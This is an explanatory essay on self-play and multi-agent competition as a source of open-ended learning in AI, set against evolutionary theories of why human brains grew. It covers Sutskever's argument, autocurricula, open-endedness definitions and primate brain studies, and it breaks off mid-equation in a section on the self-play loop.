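# Competition Among Learning Agents as a Source of Open-Ended Learning

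## The idea and the terms it needs

Competition among learning agents is a way of training artificial intelligence in which programs learn skills by competing with one another in a shared world. As each agent improves, it gives the others new problems to solve, so nobody has to write the tasks. Researchers have used the method on games since the 1950s, first on draughts and later on backgammon, Go, chess and video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2. Those results led to a larger proposal that, in a rich enough world, the same process might keep producing new abilities indefinitely, some of them as general as language or reasoning about other minds. Its advocates often point to human evolution because, according to one theory, people became intelligent chiefly to cope with other people.

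An *agent* is a program that observes a world, acts in it and changes its behaviour through experience or selection. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to obtain more *reward*, a number that a designer has tied to an event in the world, such as reaching an exit or winning a game. The training algorithm tries to maximise the sum of rewards over an episode, normally with later rewards discounted: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1.

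Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director at the time, summarized reinforcement learning in a lecture at MIT, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, on 1 February 2018. The procedure adds some randomness to the agent's actions, compares the result with the expected one, and, if the result is better, changes the policy so that the agent takes those actions more often. Learning therefore stops once the agent collects all the reward that its task can give, because no variation can then do better than expected.

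### Tasks that run out

Designers can add tasks. However, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) observe in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* that each addition takes labour and that the hardest task still limits what an agent can learn. A *curriculum* is a sequence of tasks from easy to hard, such as a small maze before a large one. It makes a difficult task learnable without raising that limit. Software can generate mazes and landscapes, but someone must still design adequate rewards for them.

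Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) called this bottleneck the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a manifesto from the AI company DeepMind. They meant the engineering problem of producing many interesting environments for agents to adapt to. They defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. By that definition, an agent can be only as intelligent as its environments allow, so researchers who want more intelligent agents must keep building environments. The manifesto compares this work to designing video games.

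Their example starts with a one-player game, in which the player places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge. A learner finds it by trial and error and then has nothing more to learn from the game. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have been playing for millennia. (Real Go also has a rule for capturing stones, but leaving it out doesn't affect the point.) White's stones and territory block Black's expansion, and White can learn to spoil any good plan of Black's. The game now becomes harder as the other player improves.

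Competition does not lead to open-ended learning in every game. Two people can learn all there is to know about noughts and crosses in an afternoon, and Leibo and colleagues expect play in any game with few strategies to approach an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Go and chess are also finite, but they are so large that agents have kept finding new ways to play them during training.

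*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* as training an agent against current or past copies of itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains the method through the reinforcement learning loop, in which an agent acts and then observes what its environment does. In a board game the environment is the opponent, so a programmer can use the same agent as the opponent, and the system then generates its own training examples.

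Much of this work uses *zero-sum games*, in which one side's gain equals the other side's loss. If the two sides have equal positions and follow the same policy, they have the same expected score, which must be zero because the two scores add up to zero. The agent therefore wins as often as it loses, however strong it has become. This keeps the two sides evenly matched, but developers cannot measure progress by the training score and have to test the agent against other opponents, such as its older versions or human players.

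An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another, without a designer choosing the order. The word comes from Leibo and colleagues, who define a challenge as a change in the value of one policy relative to others. If White learns to counter Black's favourite opening, that opening loses value, and Black reaches new positions merely by continuing to pursue reward. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports an autocurriculum with six phases of strategy in a game of hide-and-seek. However, an autocurriculum doesn't always lead to progress. Learners playing rock-paper-scissors can set one another the same three problems forever, and Leibo and colleagues left open whether autocurricula are diverse enough to solve the "problem problem".

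### Open-ended learning

*Open-ended learning* keeps producing new, learnable skills and does not stop at a fixed goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition, in which a system produces a series of artifacts and an observer tries to predict them. For a learning agent, the artifacts are its policies at successive points in training. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E denote the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

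- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. To an observer who stops learning at any point, something still less predictable always lies ahead.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series makes a later artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the set to channels with unrelated kinds of noise, novelty returns, but learnability fails because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

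Both conditions refer to an observer, and the choice of observer matters a lot for self-play. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for expert human players, who could not predict its winning moves, improved by studying them, and then lost to new ones. An average player eventually finds the program's style too strange to learn from. An oracle who knew perfect play, and judged the policies of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero only by their scores against it, would never see anything new. Duration also matters. The novelty of AdA, another DeepMind agent, began to level off after about a month of training on tasks that an automatic procedure picked from 25 billion variants. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

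AlphaGo meets the definition but can only play Go. Hughes and colleagues concede that this kind of self-play cannot by itself produce discoveries that combine insights from distant fields. Open-endedness and generality are therefore separate properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses "open-ended" more loosely, to describe agents that have no predefined final objective and must adapt to any situation in their domain. An agent could still fit that description after it had stopped acquiring skills, so the stricter definition is the better test of the proposal.

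### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever made the case for self-play inside OpenAI before he made it in public. In an email of 12 June 2017, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he described it as a key path to artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. He wrote that agents in a shared environment face exactly the right level of challenge, whether they are children or superintelligences, so they succeed by becoming more intelligent "without bound". A month later he guessed that enough computing power might arrive in as little as four years, and that researchers would find the right algorithm within two to four years after that by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

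Sutskever began the self-play part of the MIT lecture by asking what to teach an intelligent system and what its task should be, a question close to the problem problem. He answered that in self-play the agents create the environment for each other. He showed a film of an iguana escaping from snakes as an example of an arms race that drives both sides to develop. He went on to Karl Sims's 1994 simulations, in which creatures evolved both bodies and behaviour while competing for a cube, and to OpenAI's own simulated humanoids, which tried to push each other out of a ring.

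Self-play also turns computation into data. A network that learns from human examples needs people to produce them, whereas a self-play system generates a new game every time it runs, and the games stay instructive because the opponent improves along with the agent. In another talk that year, Sutskever said that data are hard to get and computing is easier (*Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*, published by Hart, 2018). His main example was OpenAI's program for one-against-one matches of Dota 2, which went from random play to beating the world champion in about five months. However, self-play produces data only about the game, and playing more Dota 2 won't teach an agent chemistry. The data are useful only to the extent that the game has something in common with what people want the agent to do.

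The lecture's most ambitious claim rests on an analogy with human evolution. The human brain grew quickly over the past two million years, and Sutskever's theory was that by then an individual's survival depended more on standing in the tribe than on lions and tigers. A slightly larger brain helps when the main difficulty is other creatures with large brains. By analogy, he expected a successful self-play programme to produce a "society of agents" with language, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others know and want), negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system. Asked about cooperation, he replied that it would be the winning strategy in a sufficiently open-ended game, so agents would learn to cooperate. If general intelligence emerges in such a society and competence rises as fast as it did in Dota 2, very capable agents should appear quickly.

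He called that last step speculation, and it depends on two large conditions. He thought the biggest open question was how to move agents out of a self-play world and get them to solve useful tasks that people set. In the discussion afterwards, he predicted that simply training bigger language models would go surprisingly far.

### What people still specify

Training "without hand-specified tasks" means nobody writes a list of skills, a reward for each skill, or an order in which to learn them. People still write the rules of the world, design the bodies agents sense and act with, and decide what counts as winning or surviving. They also choose the learning algorithm and how to pair opponents. Given these choices, Sutskever exaggerated in his 2017 email when he credited self-play with getting "something out of nothing".

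Agents that learn board games come closest to starting from nothing. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started from random play, knowing only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. But the rules of chess fix the board, the legal moves and how the winner is decided. Hughes and colleagues add that people find the play of such programs novel and learnable largely because people invented the games.

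Physical worlds take more work to set up. The humanoid wrestlers in the MIT lecture come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which Sutskever co-authored. Its thesis is that competing agents can develop behaviour far more complex than their surroundings. Its agents learned to duck, tackle and fool opponents without a specific reward for any of these. The researchers designed two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17, and four contests: a race to opposite goals, a blocking game, sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. Winning normally earned +1000 and losing −1000. In a drawn sumo bout both wrestlers received −1000, so the game was competitive but not strictly zero-sum. A successful goalkeeper earned an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because these bonuses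 made the defending look more realistic.

In Sutskever's telling, the wrestlers knew nothing about standing or balance and had only the competition to spur them. The paper qualifies this. An agent that cannot stand will hardly ever win by accident, and without an occasional win it has no reward to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore began by rewarding basic movement at every step, for example progress towards a goal or staying upright, and then phased that reward out:

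r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) · 1[t = T] · R

Here s_t is the reward for basic movement at step t, and R is the result of the contest. The term 1[t = T] equals 1 at the final step T and 0 before it, so the result counts only at the end. The weight α_t falls steadily to zero, typically over the first 10 to 15% of training. The agents learned to stand with the help of the hand-written movement reward before they learned to wrestle through competition.

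Making survival the goal still leaves the designer much to specify. In *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), agents receive a reward of 1 for every time step they stay alive, and no other reward. The designers decided that agents need food and water, that an emptied forest tile has a 2.5% chance of regrowing its food at each step, and that there are three kinds of attack with different advantages and drawbacks. They chose these settings through several rounds of balancing. *Neural MMO* concludes that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", and that it will not produce interesting behaviour in a world that does not support it. Using survival as the goal still saves work, because one set of rules replaces a long list of tasks and rewards, but part of the designer's work shifts from specifying tasks to designing the world.

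### The argument in premises

The argument that competition can lead to open-ended and general learning has six premises. The conclusion depends on the first five together. The sixth, an appeal to human evolution, is evidence that a process of this kind has worked before.

1. Fixed tasks cap learning. An agent that has mastered its task gets no signal to change, so its abilities can grow only as people write new tasks.
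2. Other learners supply new tasks of suitable difficulty. An opponent that learns at about the same rate is neither hopelessly strong nor trivially weak. The premise fails if one side pulls so far ahead that the other never wins.
3. The supply need not run out. The abstract of a talk by Sutskever, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, at the Fields Institute in Toronto, promises "a potentially indefinite incentive for improvement". An incentive to improve is not the same as room to improve, and Rosseau and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, say that the strategies available in the environment and the learning capacity of the agents set the limit.
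4. The skills gained are general. Without this, the process yields an ever better player of one game. Sutskever compared the self-play world to a school, where people learn to solve problems, negotiate and persist, and after which they still have a good deal to learn at work.
5. The computation is affordable. Self-play pays for its data with computing time, and a world rich enough to teach general skills costs more to simulate than a Go board. In June 2017, by Sutskever's account, every Dota 2 experiment at OpenAI used more than 1,000 processor cores, with very small networks and only the one-against-one version of the game. He expected the full game, five against five, to need experiments at least ten times larger.
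6. Human evolution is a precedent. If human intelligence grew mainly out of competition with other humans, then rivalry among learners has produced general intelligence at least once, in a world where nobody set the tasks. If it grew mainly out of other pressures, such as the difficulty of finding food, the precedent lapses, although the other five premises could still be true.

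## Did other people make humans intelligent?

People who appeal to human evolution often conflate the claim that competition with other people caused the human brain to grow with the claim that other people created most of the complexity a person must master, from grammar to tax law. Either could be true without the other. Children today would still spend most of their schooling on things people invented even if brains grew because food was hard to find, and grammar and law could have come mainly from people who cooperated and copied one another even if rivalry drove brain growth. Sutskever's analogy depends on the claim about brain growth, since he expected rivalry itself to produce intelligence. The claim about human-made complexity is more relevant to the "problem problem", because it suggests where new things to learn might come from.

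Brain size tripled over about four million years between the australopiths, early relatives of humans with brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and modern humans (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*). The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its oxygen (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012, *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*). Human children also grow their brains before their bodies, more so than other apes do. This keeps people small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer (McElreath, 2018, *Sizing up human brain evolution*). Larger brains must have had benefits that outweighed these disadvantages.

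### The social theories

An evolutionary arms race is a case of *coevolution*, in which the fitness of each lineage depends on other lineages that are also evolving. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs set out the theory in 1979. When foxes get faster, they catch the slower rabbits, so rabbits get faster too, and then slow foxes go hungry. The two sides may improve at different rates. Losing a chase kills a rabbit but only makes a fox miss a meal, so selection for speed may be stronger on the rabbit. Rivals can also belong to the same species, like males competing for mates, and then a winning trait spreads until later generations have to surpass it to win. An arms race need not continue forever, because it stops when improving a trait further would lower overall fitness.

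The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey applied similar reasoning to intelligence in 1976. Apes can solve harder problems in the laboratory than they seem to face when finding food in the wild, and he suggested that they need the extra intelligence for dealing with one another. Another ape, unlike a fruit tree, may respond to an ape's plan by changing its own.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this into the theory of *Machiavellian intelligence*. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) summarises the theory as the claim that primates compete within their groups to steal food and mates, typically by deception. Deception is more frequent in species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and reasoning. But Dunbar and Shultz object that the theory does not explain why animals would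 stay in a group whose members exploit them. Hoofed mammals that gather on rich pasture also have many neighbours they could cheat, but they have not evolved such deception or large brains. Deception may be something animals do once they live in large groups for other reasons.

Robin Dunbar's own *social brain hypothesis* puts more weight on holding a group together. Primates live in groups largely for protection against predators, but group life also brings competition over food, conflicting daily schedules and strained relationships. A large brain helps them manage these problems. As early support, Dunbar compared 38 primate genera and found that those with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain lived in larger groups. In this account, rivals are one difficulty of group life, and the main task is coordination. This differs from Sutskever's picture, in which an individual's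 survival depended on standing in the tribe.

Sutskever also cited a 2004 paper by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton on crows and apes. Birds and mammals separated around 300 million years ago and have very different brains, yet members of the crow family and the apes both use tools, behave flexibly and seem to reason about causes and plan ahead. Emery and Clayton interpreted this as convergent evolution, in which similar problems produce similar abilities independently. The similarity is good evidence that this kind of intelligence can evolve more than once, but weaker evidence that rivalry produced it. Crows and apes also feed in similar ways, eating a wide range of foods that are scattered in space and time and often hard to extract.

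### Comparing living species

Biologists have mostly tested these theories by comparing living primates. A typical analysis fits an equation of this form:

log(brain size) = a + b · log(body size) + c · (social life) + d · (diet) + error

The coefficients c and d estimate how brain size varies with, for example, group size and fruit eating among species of equal body size. Closely related species are alike partly because they inherited the same traits, so treating each as an independent case would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The equation therefore allows the errors of related species to be correlated.

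In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) applied a method of this kind to more than 140 species, far more than earlier studies had used. They found that diet predicted brain size but several measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien describes a broader pattern of larger brains in species that eat fruit or animal protein. Fruit is unevenly distributed, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves.

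Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, argue that the usual method has a flaw. It implicitly assumes that a species adapts at once when its diet or social life changes. In their model, brain size moves gradually towards an optimum:

dy = −α(y − θ)dt + (effect of changing body size) + (chance)

Here y is the logarithm of brain size, θ is the optimum for the present way of life, and α is the speed of adaptation. A species that recently switched to eating leaves would still have a brain size between its ancestors' and the new optimum. Across 128 species, the best model included diet, mating system and group size. Body size alone explained about 80% of the variation in brain size, and the three other predictors explained about a third of what remained.

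Mating systems had large effects. The model projects that relative brain size would triple over 73 million years, the age of the primate family tree, if a lineage moved from a system in which males mate with several females living apart to one in which both sexes have several mates. In a lineage where both sexes have several mates, switching to a diet of leaves would nearly halve relative brain size, though the standard error of that estimate is almost as large as the estimate. Few species have kept one way of life for so long, so real differences are generally smaller. Doubling group size, the classic measure of social complexity, would *reduce* brain size by 2.7%, and this effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

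The effect of diet also has two possible explanations. Grabowski and colleagues found clearer evidence that leaf eaters' brains had shrunk than that fruit eaters' brains had grown. Leaves require a large digestive system, which may leave less energy for the brain. If so, the correlation between diet and brain size reflects how much energy a brain needs, and is only weak evidence of how much thought it takes to find fruit.

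Researchers also disagree because they measure brains differently, according to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022). Shultz and Dunbar collected 44 published analyses and counted how many found a statistically significant link.

| Measure of the brain | Link with social life | Link with ecology |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, absolute size | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
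| Neocortex or its parts, absolute size | 4 of 6 | no studies |
| Neocortex relative to the rest of the brain | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Whole brain relative to body size | 7 of 15 | leaf diet 6 of 7, fruit 1 of 2, home range 1 of 5 |

Social life goes with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, while a leafy diet goes with having a small brain for one's body. Shultz and Dunbar argue that controlling for body size changes the question, from how much information a brain can process to how costly it was to grow. They could not combine the sizes of the effects, because many studies had not reported enough information. They combined the p-values instead, giving larger samples more weight:

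Z = Σ wᵢZᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

Zᵢ is the strength of the evidence in study i, and wᵢ is the square root of the number of species or other groups in it. This procedure can show that a link is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how strong it is. Leaving out unpublished negative results would inflate the total, and several studies used the same brains.

Shultz and Dunbar also ran a path analysis, which looks for the direct links that best account for the correlations among several variables. Body size, group size and fruit eating best predicted the size of the whole brain, while group size and the size of the rest of the brain best predicted the size of the neocortex. They left out the diet data that DeCasien and colleagues had used because they found it inconsistent with other published data.

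Carnivores provide a test of the theory outside primates. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) compared 83 primates with 85 carnivores. In primates, they found consistent links between brain size and diet, and some support for a link with social life. In carnivores, home range size mattered most, and social life did not help explain brain size. For instance, relative brain size has grown similarly in bears and in dogs and wolves, but bears have not become social.

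Correlations like these cannot show what caused the brain to grow. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that causation may run the other way, with a species becoming able to live in larger groups after its brain grew for some other reason. Shultz and Dunbar's path analysis does not solve this problem. They treated each variable in turn as the outcome, so an arrow in their diagram still represents an association. Humans are also a single case, and their brains may have grown for different reasons than monkeys' brains did.

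Shultz and Dunbar make one argument that does not rest on correlation. Stable groups appeared when primates became active by day, whereas tool use and the extraction of hidden food appeared later and in only a few lineages. So the demands of group life may well have come first. But this chronology covers primates in general, and the human lineage had lived in groups for a very long time before its brain tripled in size. Group living alone therefore cannot explain the timing of that growth.

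### A model of the costs and benefits

A simulation allows researchers to change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with the human past. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built one for the human brain. Each simulated female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, and her genes set the division at each age. Some of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills, and the skills bring in more energy:

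energy used at rest = K · e · (body mass)^β

K and β are constants, and e is the efficiency, from 0 to 1, with which she extracts energy from her surroundings. It depends on how well she meets four kinds of challenge:

- Ecological: she works alone against nature, for example by foraging.
- Cooperative: she and a partner work together against nature.
- Competition between individuals: she tries to outsmart another female.
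- Competition between groups: she and a partner try to outsmart another pair.

González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mix of challenges that gave adult brain and body sizes closest to the real ones. For *Homo sapiens* the best mix was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges, and 10% competition between groups, with none between individuals. For Neanderthals it was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative.

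These percentages are the shares of challenges that an individual meets, so the result does not mean that cooperation explains 30% of the brain. In this model, cooperation makes brains *smaller*, because a female can rely on her partner's skills instead of developing her own.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reports that competition between individuals set off arms races in brain size, but that these races did not produce stable human-sized brains and bodies because brains used too much energy. Two other changes together took the brain from australopith to human size. Ecological challenges became more common, and skilled adults, who had at first gained very little by learning more, continued to benefit from further learning, as they might if their group had built up knowledge over generations.

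The 2024 version follows the population through evolutionary time, and it has a surprising result: human brain size evolves as a by-product. Every individual has the same chance of surviving, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. The brain grows because the mutations that increase follicle numbers also tend to enlarge it. Simplified to one age, the change in brain size per step is:

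Δb = H · s

H is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicle number, and s is the strength of selection for more follicles. A difficult environment and lasting returns to learning make H positive. A large brain is useful in the model because its skills feed the body, but no female has more offspring simply because her brain is larger.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this follows necessarily from the assumptions about survival and fertility. If intelligent individuals survived longer, selection could favour the brain directly, and the model might produce a different result.

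The model has other weaknesses. It contains only females, who reproduce by cloning and face the same mix of challenges all their lives. Twelve of its 26 parameters come from measurements, and the researchers chose or adjusted most of the others by hand, including those for the returns to learning. They picked the mix of challenges to match adult brain and body sizes, so the match is not an independent test. The model also produces a long childhood and an adolescent stage at roughly the right ages, which is more impressive, although adjusting it by hand to fit growth data helped there too. In the model, Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before reaching the right value. There are almost no data on how early humans divided their time.

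The model also includes little of the social life that matters to a test of Machiavellian intelligence. Its contests compare skill levels and leave out alliances, reputations and lies. Skills bring in only energy, so individuals gain nothing from using cunning to win mates or status. The model shows that human-sized brains could evolve without rivalry between individuals, but not that they did, and its designers have not yet compared it systematically with competing models.

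Conflict between groups plays a larger part in the model in *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015), which concerns the ability to collaborate rather than brain size. If each of n members makes an effort x, the group achieves X = n^α · x, where α is collaborative ability. A group working against nature succeeds by reaching some absolute level of X. A group fighting other groups has to exceed their X, so every improvement by one group raises the standard for the rest. Competition between groups therefore rewards cooperation within them. Collaborative ability evolved under much broader conditions when groups fought each other than when they worked against nature, where it evolved only if costs and groups were small, benefits were large and members already collaborated fairly well. Gavrilets concludes that people probably first evolved this ability in conflicts between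 groups and later used it to deal with nature.

### Networks that evolved to cooperate

McNally and colleagues asked whether the need to decide when to cooperate could by itself select for greater intelligence. They evolved small neural networks that played two repeated games. In each round both players chose to cooperate or defect, and a player received these points:

| Outcome for the player | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
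|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, so nobody cooperates at equilibrium. In the snowdrift game, a player whose partner defects does better by cooperating, just as a driver stuck in snow would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Some cooperation therefore persists at equilibrium, at a rate of 23% in the simulations.

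Each network received its own score and its partner's score from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it could have up to 10 nodes for computing and 10 for remembering earlier rounds. A network without these nodes always made the same move. Each network played all the others in a population of 50. Fitness was the average score per round minus a penalty for every node. Fitter networks left more offspring, and mutations added nodes, removed them or changed their connections. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations, for a total of 50 million networks.

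They measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and the number of nodes. A positive covariance means that larger networks leave more offspring despite the penalty. The covariance was highest while cooperation was rising above the single-round equilibrium. A network with no nodes can do as well as any other when almost everyone defects, but remembering who did what is an advantage when some partners will cooperate and others won't.

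The networks evolved strategies that resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and "Pavlov", which repeats a move that has just worked well. Others cooperated at first and then defected. These strategies in turn favoured larger networks that could outwit them. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence rose with the frequency of tit-for-tat-like networks (a rank correlation of 0.20) and of Pavlov-like ones (0.24). In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when cooperation was rarer. So there was an arms race, but these cooperative strategies contributed to it only when there was some cooperation to protect or exploit.

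Once cooperation was common, networks that always cooperated could spread because they avoided the penalty for extra nodes, and defectors then exploited them. Populations went through this cycle repeatedly, so the gains did not accumulate steadily. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average.

Twenty nodes are also very few, and McNally and colleagues note that their networks faced only one social task. The networks did not have to find food either, so the experiment cannot establish whether social problems select for intelligence more strongly than ecological ones. It does show that a social dilemma can select for memory and computation even when the designers penalize them instead of rewarding them directly.

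### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

According to the *cultural brain hypothesis*, brains grew to acquire, store and manage useful knowledge, whether individuals discover it themselves or learn it from others. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 individuals, for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years of human evolution. An individual could know only as much as its brain could hold. Larger brains raised the risk of death, and knowledge lowered it. An individual with an empty brain of size b died with probability b²/10,000, so an empty brain of size 100 was always fatal. Individuals could find things out alone, which worked better with a large brain, or copy a parent or another adult, which worked only if that adult knew something. Groups with more knowledge could support more members.

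The simulation did not directly link brain size to group size, yet the two were correlated, at 0.72 among species that relied mainly on social learning and 0.42 among those that mostly learned alone. In real primates the correlation is between 0.48 and 0.61. This correlation, which first made the social brain hypothesis attractive, can therefore arise from learning, without individuals competing to outwit each other.

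Under some conditions, knowledge built up until it exceeded what any individual could discover. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted this as happening when an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone. Accurate copying mattered most. When the population began with social learners, accumulation became common once copying preserved more than 85% of a teacher's knowledge. When it began with individuals who learned alone, which is more realistic, copying had to be almost perfect. Intense competition to reproduce hindered accumulation. It made brains grow quickly at first but reduced variation, and many of these populations died out without ever taking up social learning.

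The claim about human-made complexity has its best support here. Muthukrishna and colleagues give the examples of tools with many parts and ways of processing food that no one could reinvent in a lifetime. A child born among such things inherits problems and solutions from its ancestors, and will master most of them by copying others rather than competing with them.

It is less certain whether culture also made the brain grow. Dunbar and Shultz object that toolmaking methods stayed the same for very long periods and do not match the growth of the skull well. They add that the benefits of copying do not explain why primates live in groups despite the serious disadvantages.

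Culture and rivalry can also work together. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) describes an earlier model by Gavrilets and Vose in which males compete for mates using tricks that they invent or copy. Rivalry makes these tricks valuable, and copying lets them accumulate. After a long period of little change, the number of tricks, the males' memory and their ability to learn all start rising together, because a good memory is more useful when there are more tricks to remember. In the 2020 paper's own simulation, this runaway growth was more likely when some of the learned behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

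### What this would mean for training agents

If the Machiavellian account is right, the human precedent is close to what Sutskever had in mind. Agents of similar ability should push each other towards greater intelligence in a world where they benefit from predicting and deceiving one another. Arms races failed in González-Forero's model because of the energy that brains use. This would be less of an obstacle for machines, since a researcher can supply a larger network without making the agents find food for it. Competition between individuals might therefore make machines more intelligent even if it isn't what made humans intelligent.

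Training based on the social brain hypothesis would need lasting groups, partners that agents can recognise, and some outside danger that makes leaving the group risky. A zero-sum game between two players has none of these. It also lacks the pressure that McNally and colleagues found, because its players cannot both gain by cooperating. Researchers would have to use games in which agents have some shared and some conflicting interests. If Gavrilets is right, contests between teams would be especially useful, provided that the members have to work out for themselves how to combine their efforts.

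If the ecological account is right, agents learn mostly from their environment, and adding rivals to a simple one would achieve little, as Suarez and colleagues also concluded. Someone would have to build an environment with many things that are difficult to find, open and remember, which is the problem problem again.

If the cultural account is right, agents must be able to copy one another accurately, and a population must keep what earlier agents discovered. Leibo and colleagues also include culture in their proposal. Training that lets only a few winners reproduce could be harmful because it might remove the variety that social learning needs. The cultural account also weakens the case for making agents repeat human history. People have written down much of the complexity they created, and a machine can learn from those records without first competing to develop the abilities that produced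 them.

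## How an opponent becomes a curriculum

Researchers can observe what rivalry does for a program more directly than what it did for the human brain. The simplest case is self-play, in which a learner competes against a copy of itself. Because the copy is exactly as strong as the original, self-play is also a natural way to test the premise that other learners supply tasks of suitable difficulty.

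### The self-play loop

Self-play repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of games against a copy of itself.
2. The rules of the game settle who won, and each side receives its reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that moves which led to better results than expected become more likely.
4. The adjusted agent replaces the copy, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, followed these steps closely. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the best version so far played 25,000 games against itself in each round. Meanwhile, the training algorithm adjusted a network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network played 400 games against the best version and replaced it if it won more than 55%. The margin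 kept out versions that had merely been lucky. AlphaZero dropped this test and used a single network that changed continually, with the newest version always playing both sides.

Zhang and colleagues describe all such methods as a population of policies and a rule that sets how likely each policy is to face each opponent. The simplest rule is to always play the newest copy.

The learner's objective is its expected reward against the present opponent:

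J(θ, φ) = E[R | the learner plays policy π_θ and the opponent plays policy π_φ]

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the learner's network and φ for those that define the opponent's. If the opponent were a fixed program, φ would never change, and the learner would improve until it had found a best response. Self-play instead alternates two updates:

θ ← θ + η · ∂J(θ, φ)/∂θ, with φ held fixed

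φ ← θ

The small number η sets the size of each step. The function J stays the same because the rules of the game don't change. But a new φ changes which θ scores highest, so each change to the copy also changes the learner's task.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, J(θ, θ) is always zero, but the slope ∂J/∂θ can be nonzero. If both copies leave the same corner of the board undefended, an agent that learns to attack there beats its copy. Once the copy has the same skill, the score returns to zero and defending the corner becomes worth learning. Learning stops only when the slope is zero, meaning no small change would beat the current copy.

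A penalty shoot-out shows the same movement with two separate learners. Let x be the probability that the goalkeeper dives left and y the probability that the kicker shoots to that side. The keeper saves the shot whenever the sides match, and gets +1 for a save and −1 for a goal:

J = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), so ∂J/∂x = 2(2y − 1)

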